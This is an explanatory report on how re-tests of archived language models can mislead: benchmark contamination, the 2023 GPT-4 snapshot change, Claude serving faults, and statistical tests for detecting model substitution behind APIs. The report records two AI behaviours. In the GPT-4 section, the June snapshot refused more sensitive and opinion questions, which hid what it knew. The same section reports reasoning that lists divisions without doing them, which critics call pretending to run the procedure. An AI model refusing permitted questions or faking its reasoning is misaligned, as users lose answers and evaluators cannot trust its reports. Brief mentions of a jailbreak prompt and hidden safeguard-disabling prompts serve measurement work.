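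OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. But in a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It also reports a major upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026, so a change in its scores since then may have several causes.

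Test items can leak to an archived model, even accidentally, when a newer model writes its instructions. Suppose GPT-5.2 prepares a skill file for gpt-4-0613 and includes the advice that a certain kind of Django form may need an "edit_only" parameter. This advice reveals what the hidden tests for one task require, though a reader would probably take it for general programming knowledge.

### Fine-tuning on leaked items

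Fine-tuned weights can store test items just as the original weights can. For example, an evaluator in 2026 might fine-tune gpt-4-0613 on thousands of solved programming problems to teach it to work as an agent. If those problems include some of the 100 test tasks, the fine-tuned model may have memorised their solutions.

The evaluator could ask a newer model to write the training problems instead, but that model may reproduce test items it has seen, perhaps in different words. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), earlier research showed that paraphrased items can get past filters that look for matching text, and that datasets derived from benchmarks can be contaminated without any exact match.

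More thorough checks also compare meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, including those of three versions of Terminal-Bench, for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The check covered only the task descriptions, not the reference answers, so a training task with an unrelated description could pass even if it had the same solution as a test item.

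### Practising the type of task

Fine-tuning can also raise a score without any leaked items, because the model practises the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured this effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

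The researchers divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe training practices that resembled the tests. They then fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN,

where r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computation used in pre-training, and c is the point at which models start to do better than chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead after allowing for computation.

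Next, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material and measured the lead again. The material was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. In a further experiment, they fine-tuned only older models and compared them with the originals. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
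|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead before the practice | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer models' lead after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models' gain from practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |

Equal practice removed almost all of the newer models' lead, and the remaining half point was not statistically significant. Practice alone raised the older models' scores by slightly more than the original lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models scored higher mainly because their training had included more of this kind of work. They report similar findings for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

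Memorised test items could in principle produce a similar lead, so the researchers changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, the model's answer is whichever option it rates the most likely continuation of the question, and it never sees the options listed. Newer models had almost no lead in this format (0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag). When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, the lead grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. The questions were the same, so the newer models were probably better at multiple choice and not simply recalling answers. This doesn't prove that no items had leaked, since most developers don't publish their training data.

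An evaluator who fine-tunes an old open-weight model on mathematics problems could add 20 points or more without any leaked answers. Unlike a memorised answer, this improvement should carry over to new problems of the same type. Evaluators may reasonably count it as elicitation, as long as they report the fine-tuning. But when comparing the old model with a newer one, they should fine-tune both in the same way, because the older models in the study gained much more from it.

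### When the first score was contaminated

The archived model may have seen test items before its first evaluation. SWE-bench takes its tasks from bugs that programmers had already fixed in public projects. The fixes were online before the benchmark appeared in 2023, so models trained by then may have learned some of them. Such a leak can raise a model's first score and so hide a real gain when the model is re-tested.

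Suppose gpt-4-0613 has memorised 10 of the 100 tasks and solves those 95% of the time with any scaffold. On unfamiliar tasks, it succeeds 20% of the time with the 2023 scaffold and 35% with the 2026 one. The original score is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 95 = 27.5%, and the re-test score is 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 95 = 41%. The measured gain is 13.5 points instead of 15, because the new scaffold doesn't improve the success rate on memorised tasks.

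The distortion is larger if the second evaluator replaces the old tasks with new ones of equal difficulty. The re-test then gives 35%, only 7.5 points above the original 27.5%. If the model had memorised 30 tasks, the original score would have been 42.5%, and the model would seem to have become 7.5 points worse. To avoid this, the evaluator would need to run the old scaffold on the new tasks too.

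The 95% in this example is an assumption. A model trained on a huge body of text that contains a fix only once may not be able to reproduce it. Researchers can study the effect by training their own models on known data, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They pre-trained models of different sizes on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Outside evaluators can't do the same for GPT-4, because they don't know what its training data contained or how often an item appeared there.

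### Newly written and altered tests

Writing a new test that closely resembles the old one avoids the copies already in circulation. GSM1k does this for GSM8K, and Han and colleagues cite it as evidence of contamination in a wide range of model families. A retro-holdout does the same for any published benchmark. It consists of new items, written after the benchmark was published, that are meant to match the originals so closely that both sets could have come from the same source.

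Newly written items work well for testing archived models, because items written in 2026 can't be in weights from 2023. But the evaluator has to keep them away from the scaffold's developers, from any newer model that writes instructions, and from the web. The new items also have to match the difficulty of the old ones, which is hard because software has changed so much. A programming task written in 2026 may involve a library missing from gpt-4-0613's training data, and the model would then fail for a reason unrelated to contamination.

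Suppose a new scaffold raises the model's score by 15 points on the old tasks and by 9 on well-matched new ones. The extra 6 points on the old tasks may come from leaked answers, but a scaffold tuned to those tasks would produce the same gap. The evaluator would have to search the prompts, notes and logs to tell which caused it.

Altering the old items takes less work than writing new ones. Rewording alone does little, because a model that has learned the solution may still recognise the problem. The alteration should change the answer, for example by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem or the required behaviour of a program. If the model then gives the old answer, it was probably recalling it. A drop in the score is weaker evidence of recall, since the altered items may be harder. Running both scaffolds on both versions of the items helps to distinguish recall from added difficulty.

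Some researchers compare a model's scores on questions about events before and after the end of its training data, and treat a lower score on the later questions as a sign of contamination. Zhang, Dev and colleagues show in *Test of Time* that this sign is unreliable, because questions written by a language model and fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same material can produce very different patterns over time. Neither a drop in score nor the lack of one is therefore enough to establish whether a model was contaminated.

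### Marker strings and date limits

Benchmark authors can put a unique marker string, often called a canary, in every file of a test so that developers can remove any page containing it from their training data. OpenAI recommends applying such filters strictly and password-protecting published tests. A re-tester can also search prompts and transcripts for the marker, and have the search tool reject any page that contains it. These checks miss copies without the marker, and someone who copies one question into a forum post, or a model that rewrites it, will usually leave the marker out.

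Limiting web search by date blocks many copies, whether or not they have a marker. Han and colleagues restricted Perplexity's agents to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above those without search, while GPQA scores hardly changed. The filter relied on the date recorded for each page, so it could miss pages with no date. In a re-test, the cutoff should be the benchmark's release date rather than the model's. If the model is older than the benchmark, a cutoff at the model's release would also block pages that the first evaluator could have used.

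Date limits don't help when the answers were online before the benchmark existed, as with the fixes in SWE-bench and many medical exam questions. Restricting the agent to trusted sources can also fail, because those sources may contain the answers. Wang and colleagues tested the agent Valyu, which appears to search curated sources such as the research database PubMed. They found no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions, but a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

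They recommend a closed collection of documents that every agent has to use. A re-tester who builds one can search it for the test items in advance and give both scaffolds exactly the same material. The resulting score applies only to work with that collection. On the open web, the agent might do better because it has more to read, or worse because it has more to sort through.

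## What is documented about changes in GPT-4 during 2023?

Even without leaked answers, a re-test can mislead if the API now serves a different model under the old name. GPT-4 is a well-documented early case. By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that it had become worse. A study from Stanford and Berkeley found that two dated versions of GPT-4 behaved very differently, which seemed to support the users' view, but it did not show that the later version had lost any ability. Much of the apparent decline came from the choice of test questions, the format of the answers, and a prompt that no longer had the same effect.

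### Two snapshots behind one alias

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and a second version, gpt-4-0613, on 13 June. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced that requests for plain gpt-4 would move automatically from the March version to the June one on 27 June. Customers could keep using the March version by requesting gpt-4-0314.

In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared these two snapshots and the March and June snapshots of the older GPT-3.5 in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* They used the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1, a low setting that makes the output less random. The first version of the study had four tasks. A revised version has eight and addresses some of the criticism of the first.

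The researchers could request both snapshots by name, so their results are not evidence that OpenAI secretly altered a model. A customer who requested gpt-4 got the new behaviour on 27 June without changing any code, but one who had always requested gpt-4-0314 should have noticed nothing. In an update of 20 July, OpenAI promised not to make changes that affect the outputs of a dated version, though the study did not test that promise.

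OpenAI had announced the switch but not its effect on any particular task. In its July update, it said that most of its metrics had improved but that performance on some tasks might have got worse. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had lost capability and thought users were more likely noticing its flaws as the novelty wore off. *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced* (Willison, 2023) also quotes him complaining about the lack of release notes.

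OpenAI published the date of the switch, 27 June 2023, so a re-tester can often work out which snapshot produced an old result. A test of "gpt-4" run in May 2023 should have used gpt-4-0314, and one run in August should have used gpt-4-0613. A test that was under way on 27 June may have used both.

### How GPT-4's scores changed

The table shows GPT-4's results, in per cent, on seven of the eight tasks. On the eighth task, a set of 467 visual puzzles, GPT-4 improved by about two points, to 27.4%.

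| Task | What the score counts | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | Correct answers | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Counting happy numbers | Correct answers | 83.6 | 35.2 |
| Programming, output as written | Accepted programs | 52.0 | 10.0 |
| Programming, extra text removed | Accepted programs | 52.0 | 70.0 |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia passages | Exact answers | 1.2 | 37.8 |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6 | 82.4 |
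| Opinion survey | Questions answered | 97.6 | 22.1 |
| Sensitive questions | Direct answers | 21.0 | 5.0 |
| Sensitive questions with a jailbreak prompt | Direct answers | 78.0 | 31.0 |

The first task was to classify 1,000 numbers as prime or composite. Half were prime, so random guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4's accuracy fell almost to that level, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 3.9, about the length of "[No]".

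A number is happy if adding up the squares of its digits, and repeating this with each result, eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Each of the 500 questions asked how many happy numbers there were in a short interval. GPT-4 wrote about 2,160 characters per answer in March but 10 in June, when it usually answered that there was one happy number.

GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction on both tasks, rising from 49.6% to 76.2% on primes and from 30.6% to 48.2% on happy numbers. Part of its improvement on primes came from the June version reasoning before it answered. The March version tended to write "[No]" first and reason afterwards, so it could reach the right conclusion and still be marked wrong.

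### A prompt that stopped working

The prompts for both number tasks told the model to think step by step before answering. This technique, chain-of-thought prompting, often helps with calculations because the model can build on the intermediate results it has written. Chen and colleagues also asked the questions without the instruction. The next table gives the accuracy with and without it, in per cent, and the gain from including it, in percentage points.

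| Model | Primes, plain | Primes, step by step | Gain | Happy numbers, plain | Happy numbers, step by step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6 | 84.0 | +24.4 | 27.0 | 83.6 | +56.6 |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0 | 51.1 | +0.1 | 32.0 | 35.2 | +3.2 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5 | 49.6 | −0.9 | 32.2 | 30.6 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4 | 76.2 | +15.8 | 27.6 | 48.2 | +20.6 |

The instruction greatly helped the March version of GPT-4 but barely helped the June version, which typically answered without following it.

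With the plain prompt, the two versions of GPT-4 were much closer. The March version led by 8.6 points on primes, and the June version led by 5 points on happy numbers. A researcher testing GPT-4 on happy numbers would have reported a slight improvement using only the plain prompt, but a large drop using only the step-by-step prompt. A re-test that reuses an old prompt on a new snapshot can mislead in the same way.

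The study compared only these two ways of asking. It shows that a standard prompt stopped working, but the June version might still have been able to work through the steps if another prompt had made it write them down.

### Calculating or guessing?

In the first version of the study, all the numbers in the prime test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's score on those 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model could produce both scores without testing any of the numbers. Always answering yes would score 100%, and always answering no would score 0%.

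Narayanan and Kapoor then tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. The pattern was reversed for GPT-3.5. They concluded that all four models were equally bad at the task and that only the usual guess had changed. Kapoor speculated to Scientific American that OpenAI might have fine-tuned the June version of GPT-4 on fewer primes and more composites.

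The written reasoning didn't convince Narayanan and Kapoor either. When asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March version listed every prime it needed to check and wrote that none of them divided the number, but did no division. They call this pretending to run the procedure, though they admit that the line between pretending and running it is unclear. In some other answers, the March version wrote out a quotient for each prime, with occasional errors. For example, it wrote that dividing 4,323 by 3 leaves a remainder, when the result is exactly 1,441.

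For the revision, Chen and colleagues added 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy on the combined set still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Always answering "prime" would score 50%, so the March version seems to have done much better than guessing, which is hard to reconcile with what Narayanan and Kapoor found.

The two teams' choice of composites explains most of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Only 906 of these 16,907 numbers have no prime factor below 30, so about 95% of the sample should have a small factor. About 67% should end in an even digit or a 5, which is enough to show that they are composite. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and removed every number with a factor below 30 to rule out such shortcuts. We would expect only about 27 of the 500 composites in the revised study to pass that filter.

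The published totals also allow a rough reconstruction of GPT-4's separate scores on primes and composites. In June, it correctly called 49.9% of the 1,000 numbers composite and wrongly called another 48.8% composite. It therefore recognised 499 of the 500 composites but only 12 of the 500 primes, the same 2.4% as in the first version of the study. If the March version's result on primes also stayed the same, it got 488 primes right. The other 352 of its 840 correct answers would then be composites, about 70% of the 500.

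That 70% is close to the share of composites that end in an even digit or a 5, which is 67%. Perhaps the March version recognised little beyond these obvious cases, but the totals don't show which composites it got right. Both teams' results can be correct. The March version could apparently rule out many numbers with an easy factor and called most others prime, while the June version called nearly everything composite. Neither result shows that GPT-4 could reliably test a difficult number.

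The March version of GPT-4 scored 83.6% on the happy number questions, which were not in the first version of the study. That is far higher than we would expect from any fixed guess, so it probably worked out many of the answers. The June version gave the same answer to most questions and scored 35.2%. This is the study's best evidence that GPT-4 in March could make good use of a step-by-step prompt in a way that GPT-4 in June did not.

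### Right answers in the wrong format

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that checks programs automatically, and asked for only the code. LeetCode accepted 52% of GPT-4's programs in March and 10% in June. The June version had begun putting three quotation marks before and after the code, marks that chat interfaces use to display code neatly. LeetCode rejected these submissions whether or not the program was correct.

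Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the first version of the study for not checking whether the programs were correct, so that GPT-4 lost marks for adding text meant to be helpful. In the revision, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the programs again. GPT-4's June version then scored 70% and its March version 52%. The difference is only nine problems and may be chance, but it gives no evidence that programming ability declined. Between March and June, GPT-3.5's score fell from 22% to 2% with its output as written, but rose from 46% to 48% with the extra text removed.

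Formatting favoured the June version on questions that required several Wikipedia passages. The researchers tested these with a ready-made agent from LangChain, a software framework. The agent could read a reply only if it followed a set pattern. In one example, GPT-4 in March found that two politicians were both Democrats, but the agent couldn't parse the reply and returned an error. The March score of 1.2% is therefore a poor measure of what the model knew. An evaluator who used only this scaffold to compare the two snapshots would conclude that GPT-4 had improved thirtyfold.

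Chen and colleagues suggest that many of the changes have a common cause, a decline in GPT-4's ability to follow instructions. They tested this separately with simple instructions:

- When they asked for an answer in square brackets, GPT-4 complied in 99.5% of cases in March and 0.5% in June. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter.
- When they told it not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June.
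- On three formatting instructions given one at a time, such as adding a comma to each word, the scores changed by four points or less. Two combinations of these instructions produced falls of 24 and 9.2 points.

The scoring behind the first of these results was strict, since most readers would accept a capital letter. The LangChain result also fits poorly with a general decline, because the June version followed the required format better in that test. OpenAI had fine-tuned the June snapshot to call outside functions in a fixed format, which may have helped with the agent, but the study did not test that explanation.

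GPT-4 also refused more often. It answered fewer sensitive questions, even when the researchers tried to get around its safeguards with a jailbreak prompt that asked it to play an amoral chatbot. On the opinion survey, it often replied in June that an AI has no personal opinions. A model can refuse a question whether or not it knows the answer, so an evaluator looking for dangerous knowledge could easily have underestimated the June version.

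Small changes in a total score can hide larger ones in individual answers. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. At most 8.2% of the answers can therefore have gone from right to wrong, and at most 4.0% from wrong to right.

Random sampling makes some answers differ between any two runs. Chen and colleagues measured this by giving the opinion survey to the same GPT-3.5 snapshots twice. Between runs, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes these reruns as the closest published counterpart to its own test of an unchanged model. It also notes that Chen and colleagues' study and several later ones do not state how small a change they could detect.

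### Behaviour changed, but a loss of capability was not shown

The two snapshots clearly behaved differently. The June version gave much shorter answers to the number problems, refused more questions, formatted code differently and barely benefited from a prompt that had greatly helped the earlier version. Most of these findings come from hundreds of questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the lack of step-by-step reasoning themselves.

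Showing a loss of capability would require stronger evidence. The June version would have to do worse than the March version even after a serious attempt to get long, careful reasoning out of it. The happy-number result doesn't settle this, because a ten-character answer is little evidence of what a model could do in two thousand characters.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to have stayed largely the same, since it comes from pre-training. That is plausible, but they didn't test it on happy numbers, and their results on primes show only that neither version could do that task. There was a rumour at the time that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse to save money. OpenAI denied it, and Zaharia confirmed to the critics that he and his co-authors weren't suggesting it. Zou told Scientific American that it is very difficult to say whether either model is getting better or worse in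 general.

The distinction may not matter much to users. A company whose software stopped working on 27 June had a real problem, even if a new prompt would have fixed it.

### Other measurements from 2023

Daily records of GPT-3.5 show the change of snapshot. In *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) sent the same 1,000 questions to the alias gpt-3.5-turbo three times a day from 5 March. They scored the answers by ROUGE-1 precision, roughly the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in a reference answer. The average was 0.296 until 27 June and 0.246 from 28 June, the day after OpenAI's planned switch. It barely moved within each period.

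The records also show a smaller change on 24 March, from 0.282 to 0.297. This is harder to explain, because OpenAI described the June switch as the first update to these models. Tu and colleagues attribute the March change to a new version. OpenAI may have changed something without announcing it, or the researchers' data collection may have changed. The averages alone aren't enough to tell which.

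Tu and colleagues also ran 20 standard language tests every month. Between June and July, 16 of the 20 scores fell, but only one changed by more than five points. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school-level maths test, fell from 78.0% to 73.4%. Tu and colleagues state in their abstract that most capabilities improved over time, yet 16 of the 20 scores in their table were lower in September than in March. These shifts are much smaller than those in the Chen study, perhaps because Chen and colleagues picked tasks on which a change in behaviour, such as skipping the reasoning, had a large effect.

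Chatbot Arena users, who compare two models' answers to a prompt and vote for the better one, rated the March version of GPT-4 higher than the June version. LMSYS, the group behind the site, reported ratings of 1201 for gpt-4-0314 and 1152 for gpt-4-0613 in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a gap that corresponds to the March version winning about 57% of direct comparisons. LMSYS had previously combined the votes for both versions under the name GPT-4, which hid the difference.

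LMSYS cautioned that users' prompts and voting habits may have changed after July, and that the March version had not faced the models added since then. The group therefore put gpt-4-0314 back online, and its results held up in the first 1,000 new votes. A later table in Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* showed that the gap had narrowed to 27 points, which implies that the March version would win about 54% of direct comparisons with the June version. Users therefore seem to have a real but modest preference for the March version. Votes also reflect style and willingness to answer, so they don't establish whether the June version was less capable.

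Medical researchers noticed the change by accident. *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* reports that gpt-4-0314 correctly diagnosed 29 written case descriptions (38.6%) on 5 July. When the researchers repeated the test with gpt-4-0613 at the end of August, it got 19 right (25.3%). The percentages imply about 75 cases, so a difference of ten could be due to chance. The alias had already moved by 5 July, so the label gpt-4-0314 is right only if the researchers requested that snapshot by name or used a service that OpenAI had not yet switched.

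### The "lazy" GPT-4 of December

At the end of the year, users complained again, saying that GPT-4 gave incomplete answers, especially when they asked for code. On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) acknowledged in a post from its ChatGPT account that users found GPT-4 "lazier". It said that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change was not intentional.

Some readers took this to mean that the model had changed by itself, but a second post, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, denied it. The post said that differences in behaviour can be subtle, that perhaps only some prompts were affected, and that customers and employees may take a long time to notice such a pattern. On this account, the fault had been there since November, and more people were coming across it.

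According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, these complaints concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had introduced that November as the next generation of GPT-4 and had not updated since the 11th. Users who compared it with the GPT-4 they remembered from the spring were therefore comparing different models, so their complaints are not evidence that gpt-4-0314 or gpt-4-0613 had changed. In its first post, OpenAI also referred only to the model and did not say whether it had changed the system prompt or other parts of the serving stack.

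OpenAI treated the problem as real. On 25 January, its *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a new snapshot, gpt-4-0125-preview, intended to reduce cases where the model leaves a task unfinished. It also announced another moving alias, gpt-4-turbo-preview. In early February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4 should now be "much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*).

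Chatbot Arena's voters rated the January snapshot about the same as the November version it was meant to fix. In the later table from Tom's Guide, the January snapshot had a rating of 1248 and the November version had 1251. But a fault that affected only some requests for code could easily have little effect on an overall rating.

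## Can an outsider tell whether the model behind an API has changed?

Chen and colleagues could compare two versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI served each under its own name. An evaluator who re-tests an archived model usually has only one name and needs to know whether it still refers to the same, unaltered model. Outsiders can often detect a change with 100 to 1,000 requests, for less than a dollar, if they have the original model's weights or saved answers from it. But the result rarely identifies the cause of the change and doesn't show how much it affected benchmark scores.

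### What can change behind a fixed name

If the weights change, the evaluator is testing a different model. A provider may change the model openly by moving an alias to a new snapshot, as OpenAI did with gpt-4 in June 2023. Resellers, who sell access to other companies' models, have a financial reason to substitute models secretly. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that checked 24 reseller endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model). Eleven of them (45.8%) failed an identity check for the advertised model. In one case, the small model GLM-4-9B was answering requests for GPT-5.

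A provider can also quantize the model, which means storing each of its weights with fewer bits. The quantized model is cheaper to run and behaves much like the original, but not identically.

Sampling settings and hidden system prompts can alter a model's answers even when its weights stay the same. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developer of the open model Qwen3.8-27B applies a presence penalty on its own service, which makes the model less likely to repeat words it has already used. Wang and colleagues compared the number of input tokens they sent to 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many providers, with the number each provider reported. At 44% of the endpoints, the reported count didn't fit the model's official prompt format, and some of these providers were adding hidden system prompts.

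Re-testers can use the same method if the first evaluator logged token counts. If a prompt that counted as 300 tokens in 2023 now counts as 340, the provider is probably adding text to it.

A model can answer identical requests differently even when it hasn't changed. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models factual questions and kept only the questions each model answered consistently. When it repeated those questions at temperature zero, which should remove sampling randomness, 1.3% to 16.2% of the answers no longer matched. A test for drift has to separate real changes from this noise.

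### Three faults in Claude in 2025

Requests can also go to the wrong server, or the serving software can contain a bug. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults of this kind in August and September 2025:

- **Misrouting.** From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a much longer context window. The share was 0.8% at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers, it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
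- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began to give high probabilities to words that made no sense in context. An English question could get an answer with Thai or Chinese characters in it.
- **A compiler bug.** To choose the next word, the serving software first lists the most probable candidates. New code released in late August exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the TPU chips, and the most probable word sometimes dropped off the list. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed it.

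Anthropic attributes the faults to infrastructure alone, so the weights presumably didn't change. But customers' results depended on where they bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults occurred only on Anthropic's own service. Two evaluators who tested Sonnet 4 on the same day through different companies could therefore have got different scores.

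A small share of bad requests can touch many agent tasks, because an agent makes many requests per task. If 0.8% of requests go astray independently and a task takes 50 requests, the share of tasks with at least one bad request is

1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33%.

The requests were not independent, because a server that had handled one request was likely to handle the follow-ups too. The misrouted requests were therefore concentrated in fewer tasks and probably harmed those tasks more. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

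Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem. The company explains that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Many users had noticed by late August, but their reports conflicted because the three faults had different symptoms on different platforms. The compiler bug was especially hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

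On 12 September 2025, Anthropic added Claude 3 Opus, an older model released in March 2024, to its list of affected models on the incident's status page, *Model output quality* (2025). Three days earlier, Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, had quoted a notice that linked the second fault only to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Someone who tested Claude 3 Opus in early September and then checked that notice would have found no warning about it. The evidence for this model is weaker than for Haiku, because Anthropic relied on user reports that were consistent with the compiler bug.

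The repair may also have changed the models slightly. Anthropic replaced an approximate method for listing candidate words with an exact one, and warned that words near the cut-off might be treated differently. Scores from July and October 2025 therefore come from slightly different serving stacks, even though both months fall outside the incident.

### Changes in the product rather than the API

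In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products, and says the API was not affected. On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. From 26 March, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session left idle for over an hour, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its choices. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt instructing the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls.

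Anthropic had tested the new line internally for several weeks and found no harm. It later tried removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and used more kinds of tests. On one test, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored 3% lower with the new line. Anthropic reversed the last of the three changes on 20 April.

An evaluator who used Claude Code as a scaffold that spring could have seen an unchanged model's score fall. The change was in the scaffold, so a test of the API would not have detected it. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by recording the product's version number and setting the reasoning effort themselves.

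### Comparing old and new answers

Most tests for a changed model are two-sample tests, which ask whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Suppose an evaluator saved 50 answers to one prompt in 2023. The prompt asked the model to schedule a meeting and offered three equally suitable calendar tools. In 2026 the evaluator sends the same prompt another 50 times, with these results:

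| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved answers | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| New answers | 15 | 25 | 10 |

The next step is to measure the distance between the two sets. One simple measure adds up the squared differences in the shares:

(0.6 − 0.3)² + (0.3 − 0.5)² + (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.14.

To find out whether 0.14 is large, the evaluator repeatedly splits all 100 answers at random into two groups of 50 and measures the distance between them. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "saved" and "new" are arbitrary, so these random splits show what distances chance alone would produce. In this example the distances average about 0.025, and fewer than one in 100 reaches 0.14, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that something has changed.

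Evaluators usually report a change if the real distance exceeds 95% of the distances computed from shuffled answers, which gives a false alarm in about 5% of tests on an unchanged model. With several prompts, they shuffle the answers to each prompt separately and add up the distances.

The same procedure works for free text, given a way to measure how similar two answers are. Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced this approach in 2024 as Model Equality Testing. They compare answers position by position and count the characters that match. The distance is then

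average similarity within the saved set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets are on average as similar as answers from the same set, so the distance between the sets is close to zero. Wang and colleagues report that the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's open Llama models.

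Trivial differences can also trigger the test, so this result doesn't mean that 11 providers were cheating. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

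### Tests that need the weights

Zhu and colleagues proposed a test that needs only one API answer per prompt but requires a trusted copy of the model. They send 100 ordinary prompts to the API and have the trusted copy answer each prompt 100 times. They score each answer by how far down the trusted model's list of likely words its words appear, on average. For each prompt, they then rank the API's answer among the 100 trusted answers by score. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If too many of the API's answers land near one end or in the middle, that is evidence that the models differ.

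In an evaluation of this test, a substitute model answered varying shares of the requests, from none to all, and the detection rate was averaged over all shares. When the substitute was the same model compressed to 4 bits per number, the average was between 39% and 64% for three small open models. With 8 bits, it was 13% for Llama and 5% for Gemma and Mistral. The test raises a false alarm in about 5% of cases, so it did no better than chance on the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. It detected hidden prompts meant to switch off the model's safeguards much more often, at 86% to 90%.

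Mei and colleagues start from the objection that honest providers also differ in their settings. API-TAIL, their test, therefore tries to ignore differences that affect all answers alike. It measures how surprising each answer is to the trusted copy:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the trusted copy gave it. The test then finds the temperature at which the z-scores add up to roughly zero, which cancels out an overall shift. It counts the answers that still have a z-score above 3. To set the limit on this count, the researchers generated answers from the trusted copy under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings and used the strictest threshold that any combination required.

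They tried it on 26 endpoints they had classed as honest, each serving one of two open models. With 200 requests, no endpoint had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. When another model answered 10% of the requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. A test cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

API-TAIL did worst when the substitute was a close relative of the advertised model. In one set-up with long answers, the previous release of Qwen answered a quarter of the requests, and API-TAIL detected this only 7% of the time. It also rarely flagged 4-bit versions on short answers. An evaluator could easily miss a small update or a compressed copy of an archived model.

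### Tests that work from saved answers

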